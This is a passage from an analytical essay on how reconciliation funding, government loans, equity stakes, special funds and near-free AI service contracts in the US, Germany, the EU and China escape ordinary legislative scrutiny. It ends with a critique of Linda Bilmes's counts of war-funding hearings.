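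Appropriators tried to recover some of the detail. In June 2025, House members drafted a clause that would have required spending plans by program, with justifications. In January 2026, six months after the president signed the reconciliation law, the Senate Appropriations Committee published the joint statement on the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Its project tables had a new column headed "Mandatory", with brackets around amounts the Pentagon had not yet reported to Congress.

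By then, much of the fiscal year had passed. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Details Plan To Increase Reconciliation Spending To Over $150 Billion* reports that the Pentagon now planned to use the whole sum in fiscal 2026 instead of $113 billion. Defense One obtained a copy of a $151 billion plan, large parts of which were classified.

Almost a year after the law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which called the pace "demonstrably slower" than for ordinary appropriations. To meet its own plan, the department would have had to commit the other half, more than $75 billion, in about three months.

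Slow spending isn't necessarily bad, since Congress had allowed until 2029 and an official may need an extra year to choose a good drone contract. The committee also has an interest in showing that money is better spent through its own bills. Still, the figure weakens the case for urgency that had justified using reconciliation, and the administration was already asking for more than twice as much again. Members at least knew about this balance, whereas they had not known about the National Reconnaissance Office's reserve.

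### The $350 billion request

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.15 trillion for defense in the annual bills and $350 billion through reconciliation. The Pentagon again published spreadsheets listing each program's mandatory and annual money separately, this time in April instead of late June. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) used them to compare the two. The table combines the CRS figures with those in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

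| Program | Requested through reconciliation | Requested in the annual bills |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Artificial Intelligence Arsenal | $29.5 billion | None listed |
| Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies | $20.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defense | $17.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptors | $12.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

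The first two lines total $83 billion, nearly a quarter of the whole reconciliation request. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees' bills and the House appropriators' bill include no amount for the AI Arsenal. Those bills cover annual funding, so the committees that normally examine a new program had no figure to raise or cut.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator, a Biden-era program to get thousands of cheap, expendable drones to the Pacific. Its staff work with manufacturers to test drones and the software that coordinates them. Congress gave it $225.9 million in annual funding for fiscal 2026, and the 2025 law's spending plan added $500 million. The new request was for $54.6 billion, about 240 times the annual funding.

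No agency can plan sensibly for growth like that, and the officials who presented the request described its purpose only in general terms. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the Pentagon's force planning, said the money would pay for rapid innovation and new capabilities, and that the department wasn't choosing one design to buy forever. That may well be the right way to buy drones, but such a general description gives overseers very little to check later, because almost any purchase would fit it.

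Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would pay for DAWG if the package failed, and whether the group would move into the base budget in later years. Hegseth offered no backup plan and said he would work closely with Congress to get the package passed. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink also declined to discuss a backup plan when Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, asked about one.

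### "Son of OCO"

In April 2026 Angus King, an independent senator from Maine who sits with the Democrats, called reconciliation the "son of OCO", after the war account that had paid for much ordinary defense spending. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the plan meant "taking 25 percent of the defense budget away from the appropriations committee", and in effect from his own committee too, and giving it to the White House. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns* reports his remarks and several of those below.

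The share King gave is about right, since $350 billion is roughly 23% of $1.5 trillion. His claim about his own committee is weaker. Armed Services gains formal power under reconciliation because it writes the bill, but in 2025 it lost control over what happened next, as Wicker found when he asked for a plan.

Reconciliation funding most resembles OCO funding in the way it absorbs ordinary costs. For fiscal 2026, the Navy requested 19 ships, three in the annual budget and 16 through reconciliation. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, asked why the Pentagon was using "extraordinary parliamentary authorities" for things an annual bill would otherwise have funded. Congress eventually provided more annual funding than the Navy had requested for destroyers and for a second Virginia-class submarine.

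In other ways, reconciliation money is less accountable than Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO) money was. OCO money went through the Appropriations Committees every year, in ordinary accounts with line-item tables, and most of it needed renewing the next year. Reconciliation money has none of these features. But it is also harder to repeat, because every reconciliation bill needs a new budget resolution and near-total agreement inside one party, while the OCO label could be reused without further political effort once both parties had accepted it.

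Ken Calvert, the California Republican who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force leaders that mandatory funding bypasses the annual process, "which is how Congress exercises oversight responsibility". He supported the programs and wanted the Pentagon to move them into the base budget or a supplemental. Appropriators naturally defend their own power, but Calvert's complaint is harder to dismiss as politics because he was opposing a president of his own party over how to fund programs they both supported.

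Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, cited three reasons for the split. He said reconciliation gave the department more choice about when to commit the money, suited one-time increases, and suited technology that changes quickly, such as Golden Dome and DAWG.

The last reason is the most relevant to AI. If a department has to describe its purchases eighteen months ahead, companies will have replaced the models it describes by the time the money arrives. Five-year money lets officials wait for better ones. But Congress can also provide five-year money in an annual bill, and could do so for an AI account while keeping the hearings, the tables and the yearly chance to change its mind. Reconciliation only adds a way to provide that money without the minority party and the appropriators.

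The Pentagon's conduct does not support Hurst's case either. Seamus Daniels, a budget analyst at CSIS, points out that the department planned to use all of the 2025 money in its first full year, so it apparently valued the flexibility less than it said. A shipyard crane or a computing center can count as a one-time increase, but a program that keeps buying new generations of drones and AI software cannot.

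Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, has been the leading supporter of the approach in Congress, and Hegseth told him at a hearing that the 2025 money had been "rocket fuel" for shipbuilding, Golden Dome and munitions. A better argument for Rogers's position than any the Pentagon offered is that the annual process had just failed. In fiscal 2025 the military spent an entire year under a stopgap law for the first time in its history, and a chairman who believed the country was short of ships and missiles could reasonably take the one route that was open. But that route let a majority of one party decide how to spend $156.2 billion, for a period that runs past the next presidential election.

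Congress can still add rules later. Daniels notes that the annual defense authorization bill could limit how and when the Pentagon uses mandatory money. The Senate committee's version for fiscal 2027 would hold back some of DAWG's funds, along with some of Hegseth's travel money, until the department delivers reports that earlier laws required. Such conditions, called fences, are common, and Congress can use them in annual bills to add some of the rules that reconciliation leaves out. But the bill needs the president's signature, and officials may already have signed the contracts by the time it passes.

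### Moving the money back

Senate appropriators chose a more direct remedy in November 2026. Their fiscal 2027 bill provides, as annual funding, nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted through reconciliation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. More than half is for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion is for Golden Dome, and $5.7 billion is for the F-35 fighter, which the committee says needs money every year.

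DAWG would get an extra $3 billion. If the $1 billion in its base request also stays in the bill, it would have about $4 billion, which is about 7% of what it asked for but almost 18 times its annual funding the year before. The committee also spread its new drone money across the military services, so more than one set of officials is responsible for explaining it.

The committee's main reason was stability. In its statement on the bill, it said that one-time funding alone will not bring progress on munitions, drones, shipbuilding or its other priorities. It added that a continuing resolution does not extend programs paid for through reconciliation. Money already provided stays available, so a shutdown would do less harm to the programs it funds. A program that needs a second reconciliation payment has to wait for another bill.

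That bill looked unlikely by December. After the House adopted its smaller budget resolution in July, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, threatened to hold it back until the House agreed to keep the government open through the elections, as The New York Sun's *House Passes Resolution To Kick Off New Reconciliation Bill* reported. The House agreed in September, but the Senate had not voted on a resolution by the elections.

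On November 12 Trump told Senate Republicans to move the full $350 billion "IMMEDIATELY", before Democrats take over Congress in January, and blamed Democrats for obstruction. The biggest obstacles had come from Trump's own party, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026). Hegseth called $350 billion the minimum, but some of his officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget, according to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026).

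A week later Rogers gave up on the figure, saying it was "not going to happen" and that any bill that did pass would have to be "skinnied down" to cover what the operations in Venezuela and Iran had cost (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). Even a small bill has little time to pass. The fastest reconciliation law on record took 28 days from the adoption of the budget resolution, and on December 5 the outgoing Congress had 29 days left.

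If a package passes in that time with the same five-year life as the 2025 money, the incoming Democratic majorities would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers, to cancel any of it. If nothing passes, DAWG depends on the annual spending bills. Until Congress finishes those, a stopgap at last year's rate would give the group about $226 million a year, unless Congress adds an exception or the Pentagon finds money for it elsewhere.

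## Loans, equity stakes, special funds and free services

Congress votes on the full amount of most of the spending described so far, even if it learns little about the details. But when a government lends money, buys shares, borrows through a special fund or accepts a service at a token price, the legislature may vote on only a small fraction of the value involved, or not vote at all. For example, the $20 billion that the Pentagon requested through reconciliation for its loan office would have supported about $200 billion of lending.

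People often call these arrangements "off-budget", but in US law the term covers only federal activities that a statute excludes from the budget totals. Today these are the Social Security trust funds and the Postal Service Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Trust Funds and the Budget*. The White House (2026) separates them from "non-budgetary" activities, which the budget would leave out anyway. In 1984 seven entities were off-budget, including the Federal Financing Bank and a corporation for synthetic fuels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Budget Status of Federal Entities*. The term is used more broadly here for any public financing that passes wholly or partly outside the ordinary budget. A Pentagon loan, for example, is on-budget in the legal sense, but Congress appropriates only the loss that officials expect.

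### How a loan appears in the budget

Credit scoring is the method for calculating what a loan costs the budget. Until fiscal 1992, the government counted the cash paid out and received each year, so a $1 billion loan looked like $1 billion of spending. A guarantee, which is a promise to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults, looked free until a default. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 replaced this method with an estimate of the cost over the loan's whole life.

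Suppose the government lends $1 billion to a company that makes AI chips. Officials estimate every future payment of principal and interest, subtract expected defaults, and convert the total into today's money. The US Code's *Credit Reform* provisions require them to use the interest rate on Treasury securities of similar maturity. If the repayments are worth $950 million today, the loan costs $50 million, a subsidy rate of 5%, and the agency needs appropriations for that amount. The Treasury borrows the other $950 million, which doesn't count toward the deficit.

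The amount of lending an appropriation supports depends on the estimated subsidy rate. At 10%, $50 million supports $500 million of loans, and at 1% it supports $5 billion. The executive branch makes the estimate, and if it proves too low, a permanent appropriation covers the difference without a new vote.

Using the Treasury interest rate also makes loans look less costly, because private lenders would charge more for the same risk. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that loans and guarantees issued in 2026 would save the government $12.5 billion under the legal method but cost it $52.6 billion after allowing for market risk. The higher figure is a better guide to what Congress is giving away, because taxpayers bear the risk that many borrowers will default together in a recession, even though the Treasury does borrow at the lower rate.

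### The Office of Strategic Capital

The Pentagon created the Office of Strategic Capital in 2022 to lend to companies developing technologies that matter for defense. It planned to make its first equipment loans in amounts between $10 million and $150 million, from a total of $984 million. More than 200 companies applied, asking for $8.9 billion. The 2025 reconciliation law raised the office's lending limit by $200 billion and provided $1.5 billion to cover the expected losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026).

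Those two figures imply a subsidy rate of 0.75%. Less than a year later, the office's budget justification, the Department of War's *Defense Strategic Capital Credit Program* (2026), put the average rate at about 10%. The table shows the rate implied by each law, bill or request. The House figures come from Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026).

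| Source of money | Appropriation | Loans it could support | Implied subsidy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 reconciliation law, critical minerals | $500 million | $100 billion | 0.5% |
| 2025 reconciliation law, other technologies | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1% |
| Annual bill for fiscal 2026 | $97.8 million | $4.4 billion | 2.2% |
| House committee bill for fiscal 2027 | $216 million | $2.16 billion | 10% |
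| Reconciliation request for fiscal 2027 | $20 billion | About $200 billion | 10% |

At 10%, the $1.5 billion in the 2025 law would support $15 billion of loans, not $200 billion. Members who voted for that law either approved a loan ceiling the money could not support or relied on an estimate that was far too low. The office's director, David Lorch, has nonetheless described its lending authority as "over $210 billion" and said it would focus on loans of $1 billion to $5 billion each, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*.

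The justification for the $20 billion request gives Congress little information for a request of this size. The main entry is two pages long and names no borrowers. It gives the year's total as $22.16 billion, although its own figures add up to $20.216 billion, and it counts 33 eligible technology categories in some places and 31 in others. It does explain that the rate rose because many borrowers are young companies with weak credit, and the office "needs flexibility not to charge undue cash interest" to them. Part of the subsidy is therefore a discount that the office will negotiate with each company.

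By law, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees must receive an annual report on the loans, but the Pentagon does not have to publish it. The office published investment strategies for fiscal 2024 and 2025 but had not released one for 2026 by May.

Its recent deals are much larger than its early ones. By late May 2026 it had provided $1.25 billion in direct and conditional financing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026). In October it offered up to $1.5 billion to Wolfspeed, which makes chip materials for defense, AI and power systems and had filed for bankruptcy protection sixteen months earlier. The loan would last 30 years, and the Pentagon would receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for up to 7.5% of the company. *Wolfspeed loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money would first go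 toward repaying Wolfspeed's existing notes. Wolfspeed must still pass financial, legal and technical checks before it gets any money.

*Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) reported on November 30 that the Pentagon was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation, which builds factories for defense production. A venture capital firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, had recently made a major investment in the company. At the average subsidy rate, the loan would need a $1.5 billion subsidy, as much as the whole 2025 law provided. In June, Democratic members of Congress had demanded answers about a $620 million loan to Vulcan, a magnet maker also tied to Trump Jr., and alleged "a staggering level of corruption", as *Lawmakers demand answers about $620M Pentagon loan* (Faturechi, 2026) reported. The members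 had no upcoming vote on Vulcan that they could use to force a reply, because the loan's subsidy came from the 2025 law, which Congress had passed before anyone had chosen a borrower.

There is a good case for lending. A borrower that succeeds pays the money back, so a small appropriation can finance a large factory, and a company that has to repay has reason to spend carefully. Private lenders often avoid new kinds of plant even when the expected return is high. But because loans cost the budget little, appropriators give them little attention. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects that mandatory programs and commitments, most of which have no annual appropriation, will make up 70% of all federal lending and guarantees that year by value.

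The Energy Department's authority to make loans has grown faster than the staff who use it. Laws of 2021 and 2022 increased the available authority many times over, to more than $400 billion, much of it due to expire in 2026 and 2028. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2025) called for changes in how the department reviews applications. An expiry date on lending authority creates the same rush to commit money that expiring appropriations create each September, but the money is lent for decades.

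### Intel and the CHIPS Act

When the government takes equity in a company, it becomes a part-owner. The largest American example, its stake in Intel, began as grant funding. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided money for companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States. The Biden administration awarded Intel nearly $8 billion for factories, and the Pentagon added about $3 billion for the Secure Enclave program. On August 22, 2025, President Trump announced that the government would take shares in exchange for the money it had not yet paid. The government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion (Bloomberg Government, *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal*, 2025).

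In exchange for shares in Intel, the Commerce Department paid the company's remaining grant money early and agreed to treat its obligations under the grant as discharged as far as the law allowed, except for some owed to the Pentagon. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, argues that this probably complied with the letter of the CHIPS Act but violated its spirit. Congress had provided the money to build factories, and the executive branch accepted shares in place of a firm promise to build them.

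The legal argument for the deal is that the act neither authorizes nor forbids taking equity. The act tells Commerce to give companies "financial assistance" and lets it enter "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring warrants or equity from companies that took the grants, but the Senate never adopted their amendment. The Biden administration read that as a sign that Congress wanted grants and loans. The Trump administration could answer that refusing to require something is different from banning it. That is true, but Congress has much less control over its money if it must foresee and forbid every use it objects to than if agencies can do only what it has authorized.

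Harrell predicted that few people would be able to sue, because a company that agrees to a deal seldom challenges it. He thought a shareholder might, and Intel shareholders have since sued both the company's board and the government, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Commerce holds the shares but has little power over the company. The department has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to Fortune (2026). About a third of the shares sat in escrow, to be released as Intel met milestones in the Pentagon program. The government can buy another 5% if Intel sells control of its factories, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. These terms protect Intel from political interference, but they also mean that Commerce can tell a congressional committee roughly what Intel's filings already tell shareholders.

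The government's Intel shares have so far gained value, reaching four times what it gave for them at a valuation reported in The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. This supports the main argument for equity, set out in Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool*. A lender risks everything it lent and can get back at most its principal and interest, whereas a shareholder gains if the company succeeds. Equity also leaves the company with no fixed payments to make while it grows. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* adds that Intel is the only company based in the United States that can make advanced chips, so its survival may be worth more to the country than the shares are.

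Nobody in Washington had said what the government would do with the stake. An unspent grant either lapses or stays on the books, where Congress can cancel it. Shares do not expire, and an administration can keep them without an annual request or a vote.

### Thirty deals and an unstated legal basis

Other agencies followed. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, which the think tank had to compile from public sources, the government had announced thirty deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, seventeen of them by Commerce. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (August 2026) found that Commerce had started to consider, when setting the size of new awards, whether a company would provide equity, and had amended existing awards for 14 companies. Another GAO report, covered by MeriTalk, found that Commerce had not documented how it monitored the chip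 program for fraud after making an award. Auditors can examine such choices, but after the department has signed the contracts.

The Pentagon's equity stakes, which include $400 million in the rare earths miner MP Materials and $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business, have a weaker legal basis than the government's stake in Intel. The White House budget office had asked Congress to give the Pentagon equity authority in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. Congress did not, but the department invested anyway. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) examines the two statutes that officials have mentioned. The Defense Production Act lets the president "make provision" for buying industrial resources, but it requires findings, notice to Congress and specific authorization above $50 million, and no such finding or waiver is public. The Industrial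 Base Fund received more than $8 billion in the 2025 reconciliation law, some of it for "investments", but in December 2025 Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund may take and did not include equity.

The department may have a better, unpublished argument, but for now Press's reading is more convincing because Congress considered the power twice within a year and left it out both times.

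The Office of Strategic Capital has faced the same objection. Its statute covers loans, guarantees and technical assistance. Mueller (2026) reported in September, in *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power*, that the administration had used the office to take a stake in Venezuela's second-largest oil company, and that lawmakers had asked for a briefing. Without passing a law, lawmakers could get no more than a briefing after the purchase.

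The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to replace this with a narrow permission. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026), the committee's fiscal 2027 bill would authorize $250 million for the office to make equity investments, limited to minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. The office could not buy shares in a company that develops AI models, put more than $500 million into one company or take board seats. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concedes that limits are better than none but objects that the bill would turn a series of improvised deals into a standing power. The objection has force, but the improvised deals have already reached billions of dollars without any limits.

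### Special funds in Germany

A special fund holds money separately for one purpose, often with its own power to borrow. Governments like such funds because building a factory takes longer than one budget period. Germany's constitution limits federal borrowing through the debt brake, which parliament can suspend in an emergency. In 2021 parliament authorized an extra €60 billion of borrowing for the pandemic, but the government did not need it. Early in 2022 a new coalition passed a law, backdated to 2021, that moved the unused borrowing power into a climate fund. The government later counted on that fund for subsidies to chip factories, including one that Intel planned in Magdeburg.

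On November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void for three reasons. The government had not adequately shown how the later spending related to the pandemic. Emergency borrowing authorized for one year had to be used in that year, so putting it in a fund for later use violated the constitution's annual principle. And parliament had passed the 2021 supplementary budget after the year was over. In effect, the court tested whether the spending had anything to do with the emergency, which no one did for the Overseas Contingency Operations account.

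The court could do so because German law lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, ask the court to review a statute, and 197 opposition members did. William Richardson, whose suit over the CIA's accounts the US Supreme Court rejected, had no comparable route, and neither did members of Congress.

The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, had been warning about these special funds for some time. In August 2023 it counted 29 of them, with about €522 billion of unused borrowing power at the end of 2022. That was about five times the borrowing shown in the government's financial plan, so a member of parliament who read only the main budget would have greatly underestimated the country's future debt.

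The ruling didn't end the practice. In March 2025 parliament changed the constitution to allow a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years. Two-thirds of both chambers approved the change openly, which answers the court's objections. But in November 2025 the government's Council of Economic Experts complained that much of the money was replacing spending that the ordinary budget would have covered, as happened with the American war account.

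### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union plans to finance very large AI computing centers, called gigafactories, with several kinds of funding. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five of them, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. A call for interest that year drew 76 responses proposing 60 sites. In January 2026 the member states changed the rules of EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, so it could support the centers.

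Under the proposal behind that change, the EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost, and participating countries at least match that amount. For a center costing €4 billion, the EU would contribute at most €680 million and the host governments at least as much, leaving up to €2.64 billion to private investors. This spreads the risk, and investors with their own money at stake may spot a weak plan that officials would miss. It also divides oversight. The European Parliament can examine the EU's share, and each national parliament can examine its own government's contribution, but no legislature votes on the whole project.

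In 2025 the European Court of Auditors found this problem in the EU's chips law. The Commission managed only 5% of the roughly €86 billion that the law was expected to mobilize by 2030. The rest depended on national governments and industry, which the Commission had no mandate to coordinate. In a 2024 report on AI, the auditors found that the Commission had increased its own research spending without attracting much more private money. If gigafactories follow that pattern, the headline figure of €20 billion will be a poor guide to what anyone builds.

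### China's guidance funds

China uses government guidance funds on a far larger scale. Each fund starts with some public money and raises the rest from state banks, state companies and private investors. Its managers buy shares in companies in favored industries. By early 2020 officials had set up more than 1,700 of these funds, which had a combined target of about 11 trillion yuan but had raised less than half of that.

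China's best-known state investment fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the government created in 2014 to build up the chip industry. Its third phase, launched in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in capital. The finance ministry contributed 60 billion yuan and six large state banks another 114 billion. State banks' money is public in practice, but it never passes through a government budget. In January 2025 the third phase helped to set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan.

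State investment funds can move quickly and invest patiently because their managers can back a chipmaker for a decade without returning to a legislature. China's State Council told officials in a January 2025 guideline not to judge a fund by the failure of a single project. That is sensible advice for risky technology, but it also makes it harder to tell an honest loss from a dishonest one.

In 2022 the Communist Party's discipline inspectors opened investigations into several people connected with the Big Fund, including Ding Wenwu, its general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. The same year they detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that the fund had backed. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence. It found that he had illegally taken state assets worth 470 million yuan and caused losses of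 another 890 million.

Inspectors acted eight years after the fund began, and after the chip group had defaulted on its debts. China's National Audit Office has also reported more than once that government investment funds left large sums idle. Both the inspectors and the audit office answer to the party and the government, so outsiders learn about a fund mainly after someone has gone to prison. China's record shows how much freedom managers have when the people who supply the money cannot easily ask about individual deals. State investment funds need not be corrupt, since Norway runs a very large one under close parliamentary supervision.

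### AI at a dollar per agency

Some AI services cost the government almost nothing, at least at first. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, began announcing temporary prices in August 2025. OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to each federal agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic matched the price and extended it to Congress and the courts. Google offered each agency a price of 47 cents through 2026, and xAI offered 42 cents for 18 months, ending in March 2027.

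A company offering the same service for free would have faced the Antideficiency Act's ban on voluntary services, which prevents a helper from later billing Congress. It would also have faced a rule that agencies generally may not keep gifts to supplement their appropriations unless a statute allows it. If outsiders pay for an agency's work, Congress can no longer limit that work by limiting the agency's appropriations.

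A contract avoids most of this difficulty. In 2004 GAO reviewed agreements under which property brokers found offices for agencies without charge and earned their commissions from landlords. It found no breach of either rule, because the brokers had agreed in advance that the government owed them nothing. A $1 AI contract is similar, and the price makes it easier to describe as a purchase.

The offers let civil servants try several models before their agency commits to one, without waiting two years for a budget line. The companies gain millions of potential users by charging $1 for a year. But a $1 purchase needs no budget justification, so no subcommittee asks whether the agency should use the tool, for what, or how well it works. By the time the introductory price ends, staff rely on the product, and its full cost can slip into the base of the agency's budget, as the cost of the National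 Reconnaissance Office's headquarters did.

In 2021 Microsoft promised the White House $150 million of help with federal cybersecurity and temporary free upgrades to its more expensive licenses. ProPublica reported in 2024 that agencies found it impractical to switch once the free period ended and began paying for the upgrades. The White House budget office's 2025 rules on buying AI tell agencies to guard against such dependence, but an agency that pays a dollar for an AI tool has little power to bargain over the next price.

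Congress can still stop an agency from using free software. A clause that bars an agency from using "any funds" for a purpose also covers the salaries of the people who would run the software, so it applies whether or not the agency pays for the product. But members have to know about the use before they can forbid it, and they normally learn about it from the budget, where a free product may not appear.

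### Privately financed computing

Companies have also started to pay for computers that the government will use. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. In a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD at Oak Ridge, the department provides the site, the companies provide the machines and much of the capital, and both sides share the computing time.

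Sharing a machine with a partner gets it to scientists years sooner than a normal procurement would. The public contributes partly in kind, with land, electricity connections, expert staff and access to a national laboratory, none of which is priced in an appropriations bill. A member of Congress can see what the department spends on the laboratory but can't easily tell whether half the computing time was a fair return for it. The partner also has a say over the machine, so a later Congress that wanted to reserve it for safety testing would have to renegotiate.

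Britain's experience with private finance suggests that such deals can be costly. From the 1990s the government had private firms build hospitals, schools and roads and paid them over 25 to 30 years. Most of the debt stayed out of the official public debt figures. In 2018 the National Audit Office found that, on existing deals alone, annual charges had reached £10.3 billion and another £199 billion was due by the 2040s. It found little evidence that the approach had given better value than ordinary public borrowing. Unlike hospitals, which still work after 25 years, AI chips are out of date within a few, so a long contract for computing could leave a government paying for obsolete machines.

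## Whether funding design caused the loss of scrutiny

Most of the money described so far got less scrutiny than an annual appropriation would have. The funding mechanisms may have caused this by removing the hearings, line tables and deadlines that push legislators to examine spending. Or legislators who preferred not to examine it may have chosen mechanisms that let them avoid doing so, in which case better design would change little. The American war record is the only evidence here with enough data to test the two explanations.

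Linda Bilmes, a public finance specialist at Harvard, collected most of those numbers in *The "Ghost Budget"* (2020). She argues that emergency and Overseas Contingency Operations (OCO) money became a second defense budget, which weakened accountability for the wars and Congress's control over them. She traces this second budget to a broken congressional budget process, a more assertive Pentagon and cheap credit, so in her account it was both an effect of the broken process and a cause of weaker accountability. In *The Ghost Budget* (2025), an essay written after the OCO account closed, she also blames it for higher spending, more corruption and longer wars.

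### Counting hearings

Bilmes searched published hearings from 1950–1953, 1965–1973 and 2001–2017, excluding those on unrelated subjects such as coffee or customs. She used software to find every sentence containing both a war word, such as "troops", and a money word, such as "deficit". She then reviewed those sentences and counted a hearing if more than two of them were about paying for the war. For recent Senate Finance hearings, she instead searched the committee's own list for "war", "military" and "defense". The table shows how many hearings counted.

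| Committee | Korea | Vietnam | After 9/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Finance (taxes) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| House Ways and Means (taxes) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Senate defense appropriations | 6 of 17 (35%) | 42 of 53 (79%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| House defense appropriations | 8 of 10 (80%) | 35 of 65 (54%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |

Her published tables give 15% for the last figure, but three out of 39 is 8%, which is the figure in one of her appendices. The Korean percentages are based on so few hearings that one more or fewer would change the Senate Finance share by 11 points. Some totals in the appendix text also differ from those in its tables. These problems are too small to explain the drop. The share fell from 69% in the earlier wars to 12% after 2001 for the two tax committees combined, and from 63% to 12% for the two defense subcommittees.

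The unequal lengths of the periods don't explain the recent Congresses' weaker record either. Twenty-four hearings passed the test in four years of the Korean War, but only 16 did in 17 years after 2001. However, attention to any war fades, and the later years of the last period, when far fewer Americans were fighting, probably lower its share.

A larger problem is that Bilmes's test measures debate about how to pay for a war, which is narrower than oversight of what the money bought. Judging by their titles, ten of the 29 recent Senate defense appropriations hearings were about supplemental or reserve-fund requests, most of them for the wars. Only five of the 29 passed, so her method must count several hearings on such requests as not mentioning war funding.

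The hearing counts in her data are also uneven, because each published volume counts as one hearing. Six of the nine Korean War volumes from Senate Finance were about a single tax bill, the Revenue Act of 1951. After 2001, Senate appropriators typically put a whole season of defense hearings into one volume.

### Where the debate went

Bilmes left the House and Senate Budget Committees out of the main comparison because Congress created them only in 1974. When she applied her test to them separately, 17 of 28 relevant Senate hearings passed, as did 33 of 41 in the House (another passage of the same appendix gives 31 instead of 33). The tax committees had discussed paying for the Korean and Vietnam wars at about the same rate. Her 2025 essay omits these figures.

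Members of the Budget Committees asked good questions about war funding. In January 2007 Paul Ryan, the senior Republican on the House committee, told Pentagon officials that they already knew many of the next year's war costs, and asked where they drew the line between those costs and real emergencies. Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary, answered that all war costs went in the supplemental. Ryan could not do much with that answer, because the Budget Committees set targets for total spending and have no power over individual appropriations. Congress kept discussing how it paid for the wars, but much of the discussion took place in committees that could not cut the money.

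The count also omits the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees. Senator Jim Webb recalled asking State Department witnesses at Foreign Relations for a list, with amounts and results, of the contracts awarded under Iraq reconstruction programs totaling $32 billion. After months of requests, the department could not produce one. A count of hearings would not show these requests or that they failed.

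Counts of hearings leave out the substantial work that auditors did. The special inspector general for Afghanistan issued hundreds of audits and reports, although they covered reconstruction, which was less than 10% of American spending there. GAO compared successive war funding requests on its own initiative, as in *Overseas Contingency Operations* (GAO, 2010). Bilmes found only two reports by the Pentagon's inspector general on how the services accounted for OCO money, though an official told her there might be classified ones. One found $866 million of inaccurate Navy transactions in a single quarter. The Pentagon has never passed a full financial audit of its ordinary budget either, so OCO funding can't explain all of its bad bookkeeping.

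There is strong evidence that tax and appropriations committees debated war finance much less after 2001, but weak evidence that oversight as a whole fell nearly as much.

### The missing pages

Bilmes also counted the pages of the Pentagon's budget submission that dealt with the wars. She found three of 227 pages for fiscal 2005, none of 209 for fiscal 2010, 14 of 275 for fiscal 2015 and eight of 109 for fiscal 2019. The wars took 23.5% of the defense budget in fiscal 2010, the year with no pages. She writes in her 2025 essay that the Pentagon at some points provided "no pages of budget justification".

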